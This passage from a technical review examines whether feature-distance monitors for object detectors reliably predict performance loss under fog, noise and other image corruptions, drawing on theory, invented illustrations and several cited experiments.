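never falls as $t$ grows. The guarantee concerns the worst case. It holds if, for some threshold $\tau$ and error limit $\varepsilon$, every image $x$ satisfies

$$d(x) \le \tau \;\Rightarrow\; e(x) \le \varepsilon$$

Six invented images show how far apart these versions are. Mean recall stands in for mAP:

| Condition | Distances | Recalls | Mean distance | Mean recall |
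|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Fog | 4, 5, 6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 |

Fog is further from the training data and the detector does worse in it, so the condition version holds. Within each condition, however, recall rises with distance (Spearman correlation +1), so the image version fails. The correlation of −0.54 over all six images comes entirely from the gap between clear weather and fog, so it doesn't support the image version. An alarm threshold of 3.5 would separate the two conditions. But an operator who raised it to 5.5 to get fewer alarms in fog would keep the alarm for the foggy image with the best recall and lose it for the two worse ones.

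A detector could easily perform better on images that are farther from its training data. If most training images show crowded city streets, an empty country road is unusual but easy, while a typical city street is full of small, half-hidden people who are hard to detect.

The guarantee holds for these six images with $\tau = 3.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it fails for every threshold that accepts any images, because the image closest to the training data has an error of 0.2. Condition averages can hide much larger errors on individual images. Suppose 100 clear-weather images have a mean recall of 0.9, and we add one with a distance of 1 and a recall of 0. The mean falls only to 0.89, so clear weather still ranks above fog, but every threshold of 1 or more now accepts an image with an error of 1.

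The image version does not imply the condition version either. Suppose error rises with distance, from 0 at distance 0 to 0.1 at distance 3 and 0.9 at distance 5. If every rainy image has distance 3, rain has a mean error of 0.1. If half the night images have distance 0 and half have distance 5, night has a smaller mean distance than rain (2.5) but a much larger mean error (0.45).

### The argument from smoothness

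One reason distance might track performance is that small changes in the features should cause only small changes in the detector's output. Suppose moving the features by one unit changes a box's confidence score by at most 0.2. A pedestrian in a training image scores 0.7, and the operator discards boxes below 0.5. If a new image shows the same pedestrian and its features are within one unit of those of the training image, the score is at least 0.5 and the operator keeps the box. At larger distances the score might drop below 0.5, though it could also stay at 0.7 or rise.

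A function that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance is Lipschitz with constant $L$. If the error itself has this property, then for a training image $x_i$ with features $z_i$ and a new image $x$ with features $z$,

$$e(x) \le e(x_i) + L\,\|z - z_i\|$$

Robotics researchers use bounds of this kind to decide where a robot can rely on a learned model. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) defines a region around the training data where a model of the robot's motion can be trusted. It bounds the model's error in this region by the largest training error plus $L$ times the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) applies the same idea to estimates of a system's state from camera images. It assumes that the error changes at a limited rate near the training data, estimates this rate from further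 samples, and adds a safety margin.

Such a bound only limits how large the error can be. If the bound is $0.05 + 0.1d$, the error can be at most 0.25 at distance 2 and 0.55 at distance 5. Actual errors of 0.20 and 0.05 are within these limits, even though the detector does better on the more distant image. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) aim for stated uncertainty that grows with the distance to the nearest relevant training data. Their method needs known Lipschitz constants and a special network that ends in splines, which are smooth curves fixed at training points. They note that worst-case bounds are infeasible to compute for most modern architectures.

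Object detection adds two difficulties. First, recall is not smooth. With a score threshold of 0.5, a box whose score falls from 0.501 to 0.499 disappears from the output, which can cut recall by 25 points in an image with four objects. Second, the error depends on what is in the image as well as on the features. Two images can have nearly identical features even though only one contains a pedestrian. A smooth head then makes nearly the same prediction for both, which is wrong for at least one. A guarantee therefore requires both a smooth head and a correct answer that changes slowly with the features.

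### The argument from training support

Training adjusts a network to be right on the training images but does not directly control its behaviour in regions of feature space that those images do not reach. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) gives some evidence that this matters. Test images that its classifiers labelled correctly lay closer to the training set, in the networks' own features, than those they labelled incorrectly, and the difference was larger for better models. The paper also tested whether each image lay inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains all of it. In a statistical model that used both distance and hull membership to predict whether a classification was correct, distance contributed more.

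This supports the image version for classifiers on familiar kinds of data. The argument gives only a reason to trust the detector less on inputs far from the training data, since a network can still be right where training did not constrain it. For example, a detector that has learned the shape of a car may recognise one in a colour that never appeared in training.

### Domain-adaptation bounds

The best-known theoretical link between the difference of two datasets and a model's error comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier $h$ with two possible answers, a source domain $S$ such as clear weather, and a target domain $T$ such as fog. Leaving out a term for the finite number of samples, they prove that

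$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal H \Delta \mathcal H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the two domains, and $\mathcal H$ is the set of classifiers under consideration. The classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal H$ has the lowest combined error over both domains, and $\lambda$ is that combined error. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H \Delta \mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal H$, between the rates at which a pair disagrees in the two domains.

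The bound follows from combining three facts. In fog, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in fog exceeds that in clear weather by at most half the divergence. In clear weather, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose $h$ has an error rate of 5% in clear weather and $\lambda$ is 4% for both fog and rain. Suppose also that the pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between clear weather and fog disagrees on 10% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones. Half the divergence is then 30 points, and the ceiling on the error rate in fog is 5 + 4 + 30 = 39%. If half the divergence for rain is 10 points, the ceiling for rain is 19%. The actual error rates could still be 6% in fog and 15% in rain, because the theorem ranks only the ceilings, so it does not establish even the condition version.

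The upper bound is also often too high to be useful. A flexible family of networks may well contain two classifiers that agree on every clear image and disagree on every foggy one, because fog is easy to recognise. If it does, half the divergence is 100 percentage points, and the bound allows any error rate. The term for finite samples can be just as large. For a family with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1,000, which is modest for neural networks, and 100,000 unlabelled images per domain, this term alone is about 2 at 95% confidence, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

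The bound also requires $\lambda$ to be small, which a monitor cannot check without labels from the new domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that domain-adaptation bounds generally contain a term that cannot be estimated. And the theorem uses a divergence between whole datasets, not the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance of a single image.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which target error can be high despite a small distance because $\lambda$ is large. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −0.5. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right everywhere. A feature extractor then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts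 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between the two distributions is zero. But the correct label for a feature of 0.8 is 1 in the source and 0 in the target. For any classifier that uses these features, the source and target error rates add up to 100%, so one that is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target.

### Feature collapse

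In this example, the feature extractor discarded the information about which domain an input came from, and the classifier needed it. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network gives clearly different inputs the same or nearly the same features. The overlap between dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' classifier is an example. In a detector, a person lying on the road might produce the same features as a patch of dark asphalt. The head would then draw no box, and the distance would be close to zero.

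A network can have good test accuracy even when its features have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. They performed equally well, although one had collapsed and gave the two classes strongly correlated features.

Collapse can also be harmless or useful. If a detector gives a car in fog the same features as a car in sunshine, the distance is small and the detection is correct, as the monotonic hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis fails when the correct answer depends on the discarded information.

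### Differences that do not affect the output

The opposite problem arises when features change a lot but the detector's output does not. Suppose the pedestrian again scores 0.7 in the training image, which lies at (0, 0) in a space of two features. The score falls by 0.2 for every unit of the first feature and does not depend on the second, which might describe the colour of the sky. An image at (0, 5) has a distance of 5 and still scores 0.7. An image at (2, 0) has a distance of only 2, but it scores 0.3, so the detector misses the pedestrian. Similarly, *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* notes that conditions which look different can have similar effects on a detector.

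A distance fitted only to training features contains no information about which directions will matter. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a version of this for Gaussian features. If a shift moves the mean without changing the covariance, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the length of the shift after rescaling, not on its direction. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the shift can learn the direction. In Balachandran's hardest uncontaminated test, with newsgroup posts about Mac hardware as the unfamiliar class, such a classifier had an AUROC of 88%, while the best of three detectors without labels had 60%.

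Choosing better features in advance is difficult. Li and colleagues reduced the features of ImageNet classifiers to the components that worked best for a given set of OOD images, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But in one vision transformer, the components chosen for one OOD set made OOD detection worse on the others. These experiments concern recognising unusual images, whereas a monitor for detector errors must also use features that relate to performance. A feature direction that reveals fog well may have little effect on recall.

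### Hard but familiar scenes

Some errors have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. A bus often hides most of a pedestrian, and a distant pedestrian may cover only a few pixels. Adding more such images to the training data would bring the next one closer to the stored features but would not make the hidden part of the pedestrian visible. Lee, Park and Kang note that a detector's confidence also depends on the size and position of the box, so objects of the same class are not equally easy to detect.

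For a classifier, an alternative is the distance to the decision boundary, which measures how close the classifier is to giving a different answer. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) recommends this distance for finding ambiguous inputs when the data come from the same source as the training data, and the distance to the training data when the source may change. A detector on the road faces both ambiguous inputs and changes in the source of the data. Confidence near the threshold could reveal some ambiguous objects, but not those the detector has missed.

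### Pooling

Besides diluting local changes, average pooling can give two different feature maps the same average. For example, if a channel that responds to pedestrians has a map of 100 cells, a value of 5 in one cell and 0 in the rest gives an average of 0.05, and so does a value of 0.05 in every cell. The detection head might draw a confident box in the first case and none in the second, but the monitor cannot distinguish them by this channel. This can happen even if the detector's own features have not collapsed.

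### Bi-Lipschitz features as a remedy

The standard proposal against feature collapse is to train the network so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. The feature extractor $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \le \|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

with $L_1$ greater than zero. The lower limit is called sensitivity, and it prevents different inputs from getting the same features. The upper limit is called smoothness, and it prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes the property as indispensable for good uncertainty estimates.

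A common way to pursue it uses residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, so that $f(x) = x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights to limit how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by a factor of at most $c < 1$, the correction can cancel only part of the original difference:

$$(1-c)\|x-x'\| \le \|f(x)-f(x')\| \le (1+c)\|x-x'\|$$

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) combines this with an output layer that becomes uncertain far from the training data. On problems with two-dimensional inputs, its 12-layer network was uncertain in regions without training data, where ordinary networks stayed confident.

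The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors from each block multiply. With $c = 0.9$ and ten blocks, the lower limit is $0.1^{10}$, or one ten-billionth, of the original distance. Real networks may preserve far more of the distance, but the formula does not guarantee it.

A more basic obstacle is that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz, as Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*. Around any image, one can change the pixels in some directions with almost no effect on the features. Many tiny steps in such directions can lead far from the original image while the features hardly change. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers, and a pooled vector may contain 256, so the map from image to pooled vector cannot be bi-Lipschitz.

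Smith and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the method often helps anyway. Under certain conditions, the features preserve coarse differences between images, meaning differences that extend over large areas. They could not prove that these conditions hold in every layer. Even if the conditions do hold, the explanation does not cover fine detail. In a 20 × 20 feature map of a 640-pixel image, each cell spans 32 pixels, so a pedestrian 16 pixels wide is too small for the explanation to apply.

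Preserving pixel distances may not even be desirable. Brightening every pixel of a 640 × 640 grey image by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by a straight-line distance of 32. Changing every pixel of a pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall by 0.5 moves the image by only about 13, although the pedestrian matters far more to the detector. Postels and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why stronger bi-Lipschitz regularisation did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates in their experiments. They saw a clear benefit from stronger regularisation only for a method that trains the features to reconstruct the image.

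Their results also show that density in a regularised feature space can still rank errors badly. They tested the method of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which uses spectral normalisation and then fits Gaussians to the features. The first task was to label every pixel in simulated driving scenes where the time of day and the rain changed. Feature density separated wrong pixels from correct ones with an AUROC of 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing. The entropy of an ordinary network's class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, reached 85.4%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, feature density scored 67.3% and entropy 78.2%. Feature density was worse than entropy at identifying errors in both tasks, though neither task is object detection.

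Most detectors in use have had no such training. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, point out that one cannot assume smoothness in a detector someone else has trained. They monitor the layers with residual connections, relying on evidence from classifiers that these connections preserve a fair amount of sensitivity by themselves.

### Circular tests

Theory does not settle whether distance tracks performance, so researchers have to measure both and compare them. The comparison is informative only if the two measurements are independent. Balachandran retracted a result that failed this requirement. An earlier version of *Decodable but Not Detectable* compared the AUROC of a classifier trained with OOD labels to that of the best detector that did not use them. It reported that the gap between the two grew as OOD data came closer to the training data, with a Pearson correlation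 of −0.79 between the gap and shift severity.

Balachandran measured the severity of a shift by the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, which is how well that distance detects the shift. In eight of the nine dataset pairs, the Mahalanobis distance was also the best detector without labels, so Balachandran subtracted the same AUROC to calculate the gap. For scientific documents, for example, the severity was 0.862 and the gap was 0.959 − 0.862 = 0.097. A higher Mahalanobis AUROC therefore raised the severity and lowered the gap, which pushed the correlation towards −1 regardless of the data.

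Balachandran then measured severity with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two datasets, computed on features from a network that played no part in detection. The correlation fell to −0.035. Nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the original evidence for one had disappeared.

The retracted correlation did not involve model accuracy, so it is not evidence against the monotonic hypothesis. But a test of the hypothesis can go wrong in the same way. If researchers rank fog conditions by feature distance, call the ranking "severity", and then report that feature distance rises with severity, they have learned nothing about the detector. They need a measure of severity that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the simulated fog density, and a performance score computed from labelled boxes. The correlation of 0.85 that Becker and colleagues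 found between separability and lost mAP avoids this problem because separability is computed from the features and mAP is computed using the labelled boxes.

A test can also mislead if it labels familiar data as OOD. In one document benchmark that Balachandran examined, office memos counted as OOD although the model had trained on them and the monitor's reference data included them. A Mahalanobis distance, computed on measurements of how the model reacts to small internal disturbances, had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the model and refitted the monitor, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. The benchmark had caused the low score, because the monitor had correctly placed the memos close to its training data. A detector monitor could score poorly for the same reason if a test counted night scenes as OOD when the training set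 already contained them.

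## Controlled experiments: corrupting images step by step

Researchers can test the monotonic hypothesis by deliberately corrupting labelled photographs. They add blur, noise, fog or compression at several strengths, called severities, and run the detector and the monitor on every version. Most corruptions leave the objects in place, so the original labels still apply. This gives an mAP and a set of feature distances for each severity, all computed on the same scenes. Using the same scenes matters because real foggy images would also differ from clear ones in traffic, lighting and number of pedestrians, any of which could change the mAP.

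Becker and colleagues use two published sets of corruptions, each with five severities. In this study, the robustness set has 19 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it for image classifiers, and Michaelis and colleagues applied it to object detectors. The quality set, from Agnolucci and colleagues' research on image quality, has 24 types, including colour shifts and excessive sharpening. Detectors generally lose more mAP on the robustness set, which disrupts the shapes and structures they rely on.

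Severity levels are not comparable across types of corruption. For example, blur at severity 3 may hide most of the pedestrians in an image, while a colour shift at severity 3 hides none.

### Standard distances on COCO

For their main test, Becker and colleagues applied mixtures of corruptions to COCO's validation photographs and ran four detectors already trained on COCO on them: YOLOv9-m, YOLOv10-m, YOLOv11-m and the transformer RT-DETR-l. Their charts show the mAP of all four falling steadily as severity rises.

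They evaluate the monitors by AUROC, with corrupted images as the positive cases. AUROC is only a proxy for distance, but it rises as the distances of corrupted images separate from those of clean ones. The table also shows how many corrupted images each monitor misses when its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean images. The first three rows use unmodified features from YOLOv10-m.

| Monitor | AUROC, severity 1 | AUROC, severity 5 | Missed, severity 1 | Missed, severity 5 |
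|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.9% | 74.6% | 80% | 57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.9% | 78.9% | 83% | 66% |
| Gram matrices | 63.9% | 85.9% | 84% | 46% |
| Confidence of RetinaNet, another detector | 52.9% | 77.7% | 90% | 53% |
| CLIP-IQA, distance to prototype | 49.4% | 45.8% | 97% | 99% |
| ARNIQA, distance to prototype | 73.6% | 85.7% | 56% | 37% |
| Trained degradation distance | 88.6% | 97.1% | 26% | 9% |

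As the monotonic hypothesis predicts, the three standard distances separate corrupted images from clean ones better at severity 5 than at severity 1, and mAP is lower at severity 5. They would still make poor alarms, because even at severity 5 the Mahalanobis distance misses more than half of the corrupted images. Nearest neighbours has a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance but misses more images at this threshold, so AUROC alone is not enough to choose between them.

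The comparison with confidence is less flattering to feature distance than one might expect. At severity 5, RetinaNet's confidence does about as well as the nearest-neighbour distance. The features help more with mild corruption, where confidence is close to guessing. (The scores come from different detectors, so small differences mean little.)

CLIP-IQA and ARNIQA are networks that judge image quality without using the detector's features. CLIP-IQA builds on CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. In its feature space, heavily corrupted images lie slightly closer to the clean prototype than mildly corrupted ones do. A variant, CLIP-IQA+, shows the same decline, from 49.9% to 45.3%. Becker and colleagues attribute this to features that mainly describe what a picture contains. For both distances, the relation with mAP across the five severities is the reverse of what the hypothesis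 requires. ARNIQA, which learned from distorted images, beats the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances at both severities.

Becker and colleagues also test a monitor that uses activation histograms, which they take from a related 2026 paper, *Operational readiness for object detection*. An activation histogram counts how many of a layer's values fall into each range, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 2. *HAct* (2023) describes such a monitor for a classifier. The monitor averages the histograms of each class's training images and raises an alarm if a new image's histogram is too far from the average for its predicted class. On COCO images corrupted at severity 1, the histogram monitor missed 89% of the images, which is worse than all three standard distances. At severity 5 it missed 40%, which is better than all three, so the best choice of monitor depends on how severe the corruption it must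 detect is.

### A distance trained to recognise damage

The last row of the table uses the small extra network described earlier, which Becker and colleagues train in five steps:

1. Draw a random chain of distortions from seven groups (blur, noise, compression, brightness, colour, spatial distortion, and sharpness or contrast), with at most one from each group.
2. Apply the chain to two different photographs, choosing the strength of each distortion separately for each photograph.
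3. Cut out the centre of each result, half as wide and half as tall, and enlarge it to full size. The enlarged crop has similar content but less real detail, and serves as a "hard negative".
4. Turn the backbone features of every image into one vector.
5. Adjust the network so that the two photographs with the same chain get similar vectors, and all other images in the batch get different ones.

The last step uses a contrastive loss. For a vector $a$, its partner $b$ and the other vectors $n$, it is

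$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(a,b)/t}}{e^{\cos(a,b)/t} + \sum_n e^{\cos(a,n)/t}}$$

where $t$ is a constant that controls how strongly similar vectors count. Take $t = 0.5$, a cosine of 0.9 between the partners, and cosines of 0.1 and −0.2 with two other images. The loss is 0.27. If the first of the two is a hard negative with a cosine of 0.8, the loss rises to 0.66. Training therefore works hardest to separate images that show similar things at different quality. Without hard negatives, the AUROC was 86.0% at severity 1 and only 91.5% at severity 5.

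The prototype is the average vector of clean training images. The method works about equally well on the other three detectors, with AUROCs of 84% to 88% at severity 1 and 96% to 97% at severity 5.

This kind of training conflicts with the detector's own, because a good detector learns to ignore mild noise, while the monitor has to respond to it. When Becker and colleagues retrained the backbone of YOLOv10-m with the monitor's objective alone, its mAP for people dropped severely. Training for both objectives recovered much of the loss but not all of it, so they keep the monitor's training separate in the main experiments. A distance trained this way can be large for damage that has little effect on detection.

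The distance is also insensitive to scene content, even across datasets. When the clean and corrupted images came from both COCO and VisDrone, a drone footage dataset, the AUROC still rose from 83.5% at severity 1 to 96.0% at severity 5. This insensitivity prevents false alarms on new scenes. But a detector trained on COCO would probably miss many of the tiny vehicles in drone footage, and a distance that stays small on all clean images can't reveal that drop in performance.

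### Severity within a single corruption type

Averages over mixed corruptions can hide corruption types for which distance does not rise with severity, so Becker and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between severity and mean distance separately for each type. With five severity levels, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and a correlation of −0.9 means the order is almost completely reversed.

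For the quality set, which supplied the training distortions, 17 of 24 types had a perfect correlation. For the robustness set, only 5 of 19 did, and the correlation was negative for seven. These examples show how differently the types behave:

| Corruption (set) | Spearman, severity and distance | AUROC, severity 1 | AUROC, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (robustness) | 1.0 | 54.7% | 98.6% |
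| Snow (robustness) | 0.9 | 82.9% | 99.3% |
| Fog (robustness) | 0.6 | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Gaussian noise (robustness) | −0.9 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Elastic warping (robustness) | −0.7 | 92.7% | 89.0% |
| Darkening (quality) | 1.0 | 48.9% | 98.1% |
| Linear contrast (quality) | 0.3 | 48.2% | 56.9% |

If mAP falls as Gaussian noise increases, as Becker and colleagues report for most corruption types, the noise breaks the monotonic hypothesis, because the mean distance shrinks as the detector gets worse. An alarm that only separates noisy images from clean ones would still work, since nearly every noisy image is farther from the training data than nearly every clean one. But an operator who used the distance to decide how much to slow a vehicle would tend to slow it less as the noise got worse. Elastic warping is more serious because the AUROC itself falls, to 84.9% at severity 4, so the monitor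 separates strongly warped images from clean ones less well than it separates mildly warped ones.

Becker and colleagues point out that the published severities do not always correspond to equal or even orderly steps in lost information. The training procedure may also contribute, because the two photographs in a pair share the same chain of distortions but not the same strengths. The loss therefore trains the network to place mild and strong blur close together, and it does not require stronger damage to lie further from the clean prototype.

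A perfect correlation doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. Mean distance rises at every step of darkening, but the AUROC stays at or below 51% up to severity 4. The monitor also barely detects changes in linear contrast. This may be harmless, because Becker and colleagues report that such changes reduce the detector's mAP comparatively little, so small distances do go with small losses here.

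### From simulated to real weather

Becker and colleagues then tested the monitor on real driving images from two datasets, Seeing Through Fog and BDD100K. They compared clear-weather images with images of severe weather and removed ambiguous rain images, such as those showing only a wet road. They also trained a second version of the monitor with simulated weather.

| Real condition | AUROC, no weather in training | AUROC, simulated weather in training |
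|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, Seeing Through Fog | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Dense fog, Seeing Through Fog | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| Heavy rain, Seeing Through Fog | 78.8% | 86.7% |
| Heavy rain, BDD100K | 65.0% | 88.5% |

These results are much weaker than those on simulated weather. When its training included no weather, the monitor separated simulated fog from clean COCO images with an AUROC of at least 98.7% at every severity, but managed only 77.4% on real dense fog. For snow, even the mildest simulation (82.9%) was easier to detect than real heavy snow (68.9%). The simulated and real tests use different photographs, so the weather itself doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, it would be unwise to expect the figures for simulated corruption to hold on the road.

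The last column also casts doubt on using separability to rank conditions. Adding simulated weather to the training moved heavy rain in BDD100K from the least separable condition to the most separable. The images and the detector were unchanged, so the detector's mAP on those images was too. Assuming no ties, at most one of the two rankings can match the true order of detection performance. The weather results do not include mAP, so it is unclear whether either does.

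Becker and colleagues describe their distance score as a warning that imaging conditions have changed, and write that it is "not intended as a calibrated predictor of task failure". They chose this goal because developers rarely have labelled examples of every failure that might occur after deployment.

### Three levels of fog

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) compares distance with performance as simulated fog gets denser. The evidence is indirect because the two networks studied, U3HS and Prior2Former, are segmentation networks, not detectors. The images come from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The monitor averages U3HS's encoder features over all cells and fits a Gaussian mixture, a density made of several bell-shaped components, to the vectors of the training images. Performance is the IoU of predicted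 and true regions, averaged over the classes (mIoU).

| Fog density | AUROC of the monitor | mIoU, U3HS | mIoU, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8% | 58.8% | 75.8% |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 56.2% | 73.6% |
| 0.02 | 98.5% | 51.9% | 68.5% |

Denser fog is easier to detect, and both networks do worse in it, as the monotonic hypothesis predicts. The Pearson correlation between AUROC and mIoU is −0.96 for U3HS and −0.93 for Prior2Former. Each correlation rests on only three points, and with so few, unrelated quantities would produce one at least as strong as −0.96 about 18% of the time under the usual assumptions.

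The rise in AUROC is also far from proportional to the loss in mIoU. Between the first two fog levels, the AUROC rises by 19 points and U3HS loses 2.6 points of mIoU. Between the last two, the AUROC rises by only 11 points, but U3HS loses 4.3 points of mIoU. A user who estimated the mIoU loss from the AUROC would therefore underestimate the second loss.

In another experiment, Schmidt and colleagues added the same kind of fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of unexpected obstacles on roads. This time the networks had to mark the pixels of unfamiliar objects, and were scored by average precision over pixels. As the fog thickened, the monitor's AUROC rose from 60.5% to 70.3% and then 88.2%. U3HS's average precision fell from 55.8% without fog to 49.6% at the middle density, then recovered to 50.1%. Prior2Former's rose at every step, from 66.6% without fog to 69.6% in the densest fog.

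In denser fog, Prior2Former labelled familiar classes less accurately but had higher average precision on unfamiliar obstacles. The two results come from different photographs, and its false-alarm rate on obstacles rose slightly in the densest fog. Even so, whether performance falls with distance can depend on the performance measure.

Schmidt and colleagues also simulated camera faults with 50 levels of Gaussian noise and 20 sizes of white patch, which covered 0.7% to 11.9% of the image. The Spearman correlation between severity and AUROC was 0.99 for noise and over 0.99 for patches. These correlations are based on many more data points than the fog results. They show that the monitor can rank the severity of a fault, but not how much the fault harms the network, because they do not include mIoU.

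### Noise in a simulated town

The most direct test of the monotonic hypothesis is Chen and Wang's (2025) master's thesis, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, from Chalmers University of Technology and written with Volvo Cars. Chen and Wang state the hypothesis explicitly and say it needs testing before anyone relies on the monitor. Their images come from CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies exact labels automatically. They trained the YOLOv5s detector on 32,608 images from seven simulated towns, and it reached an mAP of 94% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

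The monitor measures the Euclidean distance between an image's backbone features and the centre of the training features. Chen and Wang used the backbone they had trained themselves, after considering ResNet-50, a general image classifier, and a YOLO backbone with its public weights. For each town, they took 3,000 images and added more than 20 levels of Gaussian noise, which makes an image grainy, and of mosaic noise, which breaks it into blocks. They measured performance as the IoU between the detected regions and the simulator's object masks.

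In their plots, IoU falls as distance grows, for both kinds of noise and in every town they show. This supports the condition version of the hypothesis within each kind of noise, with many more noise levels than the usual five. The plots also include unrelated COCO photographs, which have large distances and very low IoU. Those points are weaker evidence because a photograph that shows an animal and none of the detector's ten classes cannot have a high IoU, even when the detector correctly draws no box.

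The differences in feature distance between towns are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Clean images from Town10 had distances of about 180 to 200, and adding noise increased these distances only slightly. Clean images from other towns had distances of 220 to 260. The detector had trained on seven towns, so many of these images were probably similar to its training data and easy to detect objects in. If it performs better on them than on very noisy Town10 images, distance ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

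Chen and Wang propose an alarm threshold of about 240 and test it on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. When they removed the images that the monitor flagged, the mean IoU of the rest rose from 0.0284 to 0.0354. They describe this as a 24.6% improvement, but the absolute gain is only 0.007, and an IoU of 0.0354 means that the detections barely overlap the real objects. Perhaps more importantly, the monitor accepted images on which the detector had almost completely failed, so a threshold chosen to separate groups of images does not necessarily separate good detections from bad ones.

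### Equal distances, unequal losses

Within one corruption type, these experiments are a weak test of whether distance predicts performance, because any measure that rises with severity will track lost mAP if that rises too. For example, a monitor that responded only to graininess would rank five levels of noise perfectly. A harder test is whether the same distance corresponds to the same loss in mAP under noise, blur and fog.

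Let $f_c(d)$ be the mAP lost at distance $d$ under corruption type $c$, and suppose that every such curve rises smoothly. The condition version can hold across corruption types only if the curves coincide wherever they cover the same distances. For example, if noise lowers mAP more than blur does at distance 2, then blur at a distance slightly above 2 still lowers mAP less than noise does at 2. The larger distance then has the smaller loss, which violates the hypothesis.

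Six invented conditions show what this means for an alarm:

| Condition | Distance | mAP points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, severity 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Blur, severity 1 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Noise, severity 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Blur, severity 2 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 3.0 | 6 |
| Blur, severity 3 | 3.5 | 16 |

The Spearman correlation between distance and performance loss is +1 for noise and blur separately, but 0.71 across all six conditions. With a distance threshold of 2.7, the monitor flags noise that lowers performance by 6 points but misses blur that lowers it by 12.

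Chen and Wang's plots suggest that this happens in practice. The curves for the two kinds of noise start at nearly the same point, where the noise is negligible, but IoU generally falls more steeply with distance under Gaussian noise, so a grainy image tends to have a lower IoU than a blocky one at the same distance. The slopes also differ between towns, so a distance threshold that limits the drop in IoU in one town may not do so in another.

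The best evidence on the other side comes from Becker and colleagues, who found a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between separability and lost mAP over 120 conditions. That total would fit 24 corruption types at five severities each. If so, only 240 of the 7,140 possible pairs of conditions compare two severities of the same type, so agreement within types cannot explain the correlation by itself. But another 5,520 pairs differ in both type and severity. In many of those, the higher severity probably brings both greater separability and greater loss, which could account for much of the agreement. Measuring the correlation across types at a fixed severity would help remove this effect. Even if severity does not inflate the correlation, a value of 0.85 typically means that separability puts about one pair of conditions in six in the wrong order of lost mAP.

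A proper test would compare mAP losses at matched distances, which requires the mean distance and the mAP for every combination of corruption type and severity. Becker and colleagues come close. They chart the mAP loss of YOLOv10-m for each combination and tabulate the AUROC, but for distance itself they report only its rank correlation with severity. AUROC is a poor substitute for distance because it is above 99% for 66 of the 95 combinations in the robustness set, regardless of how much mAP the detector loses. Schmidt and colleagues report performance for only one kind of corruption, fog. Chen and Wang plot distance against performance for two kinds of noise but do not compare them at matched distances.

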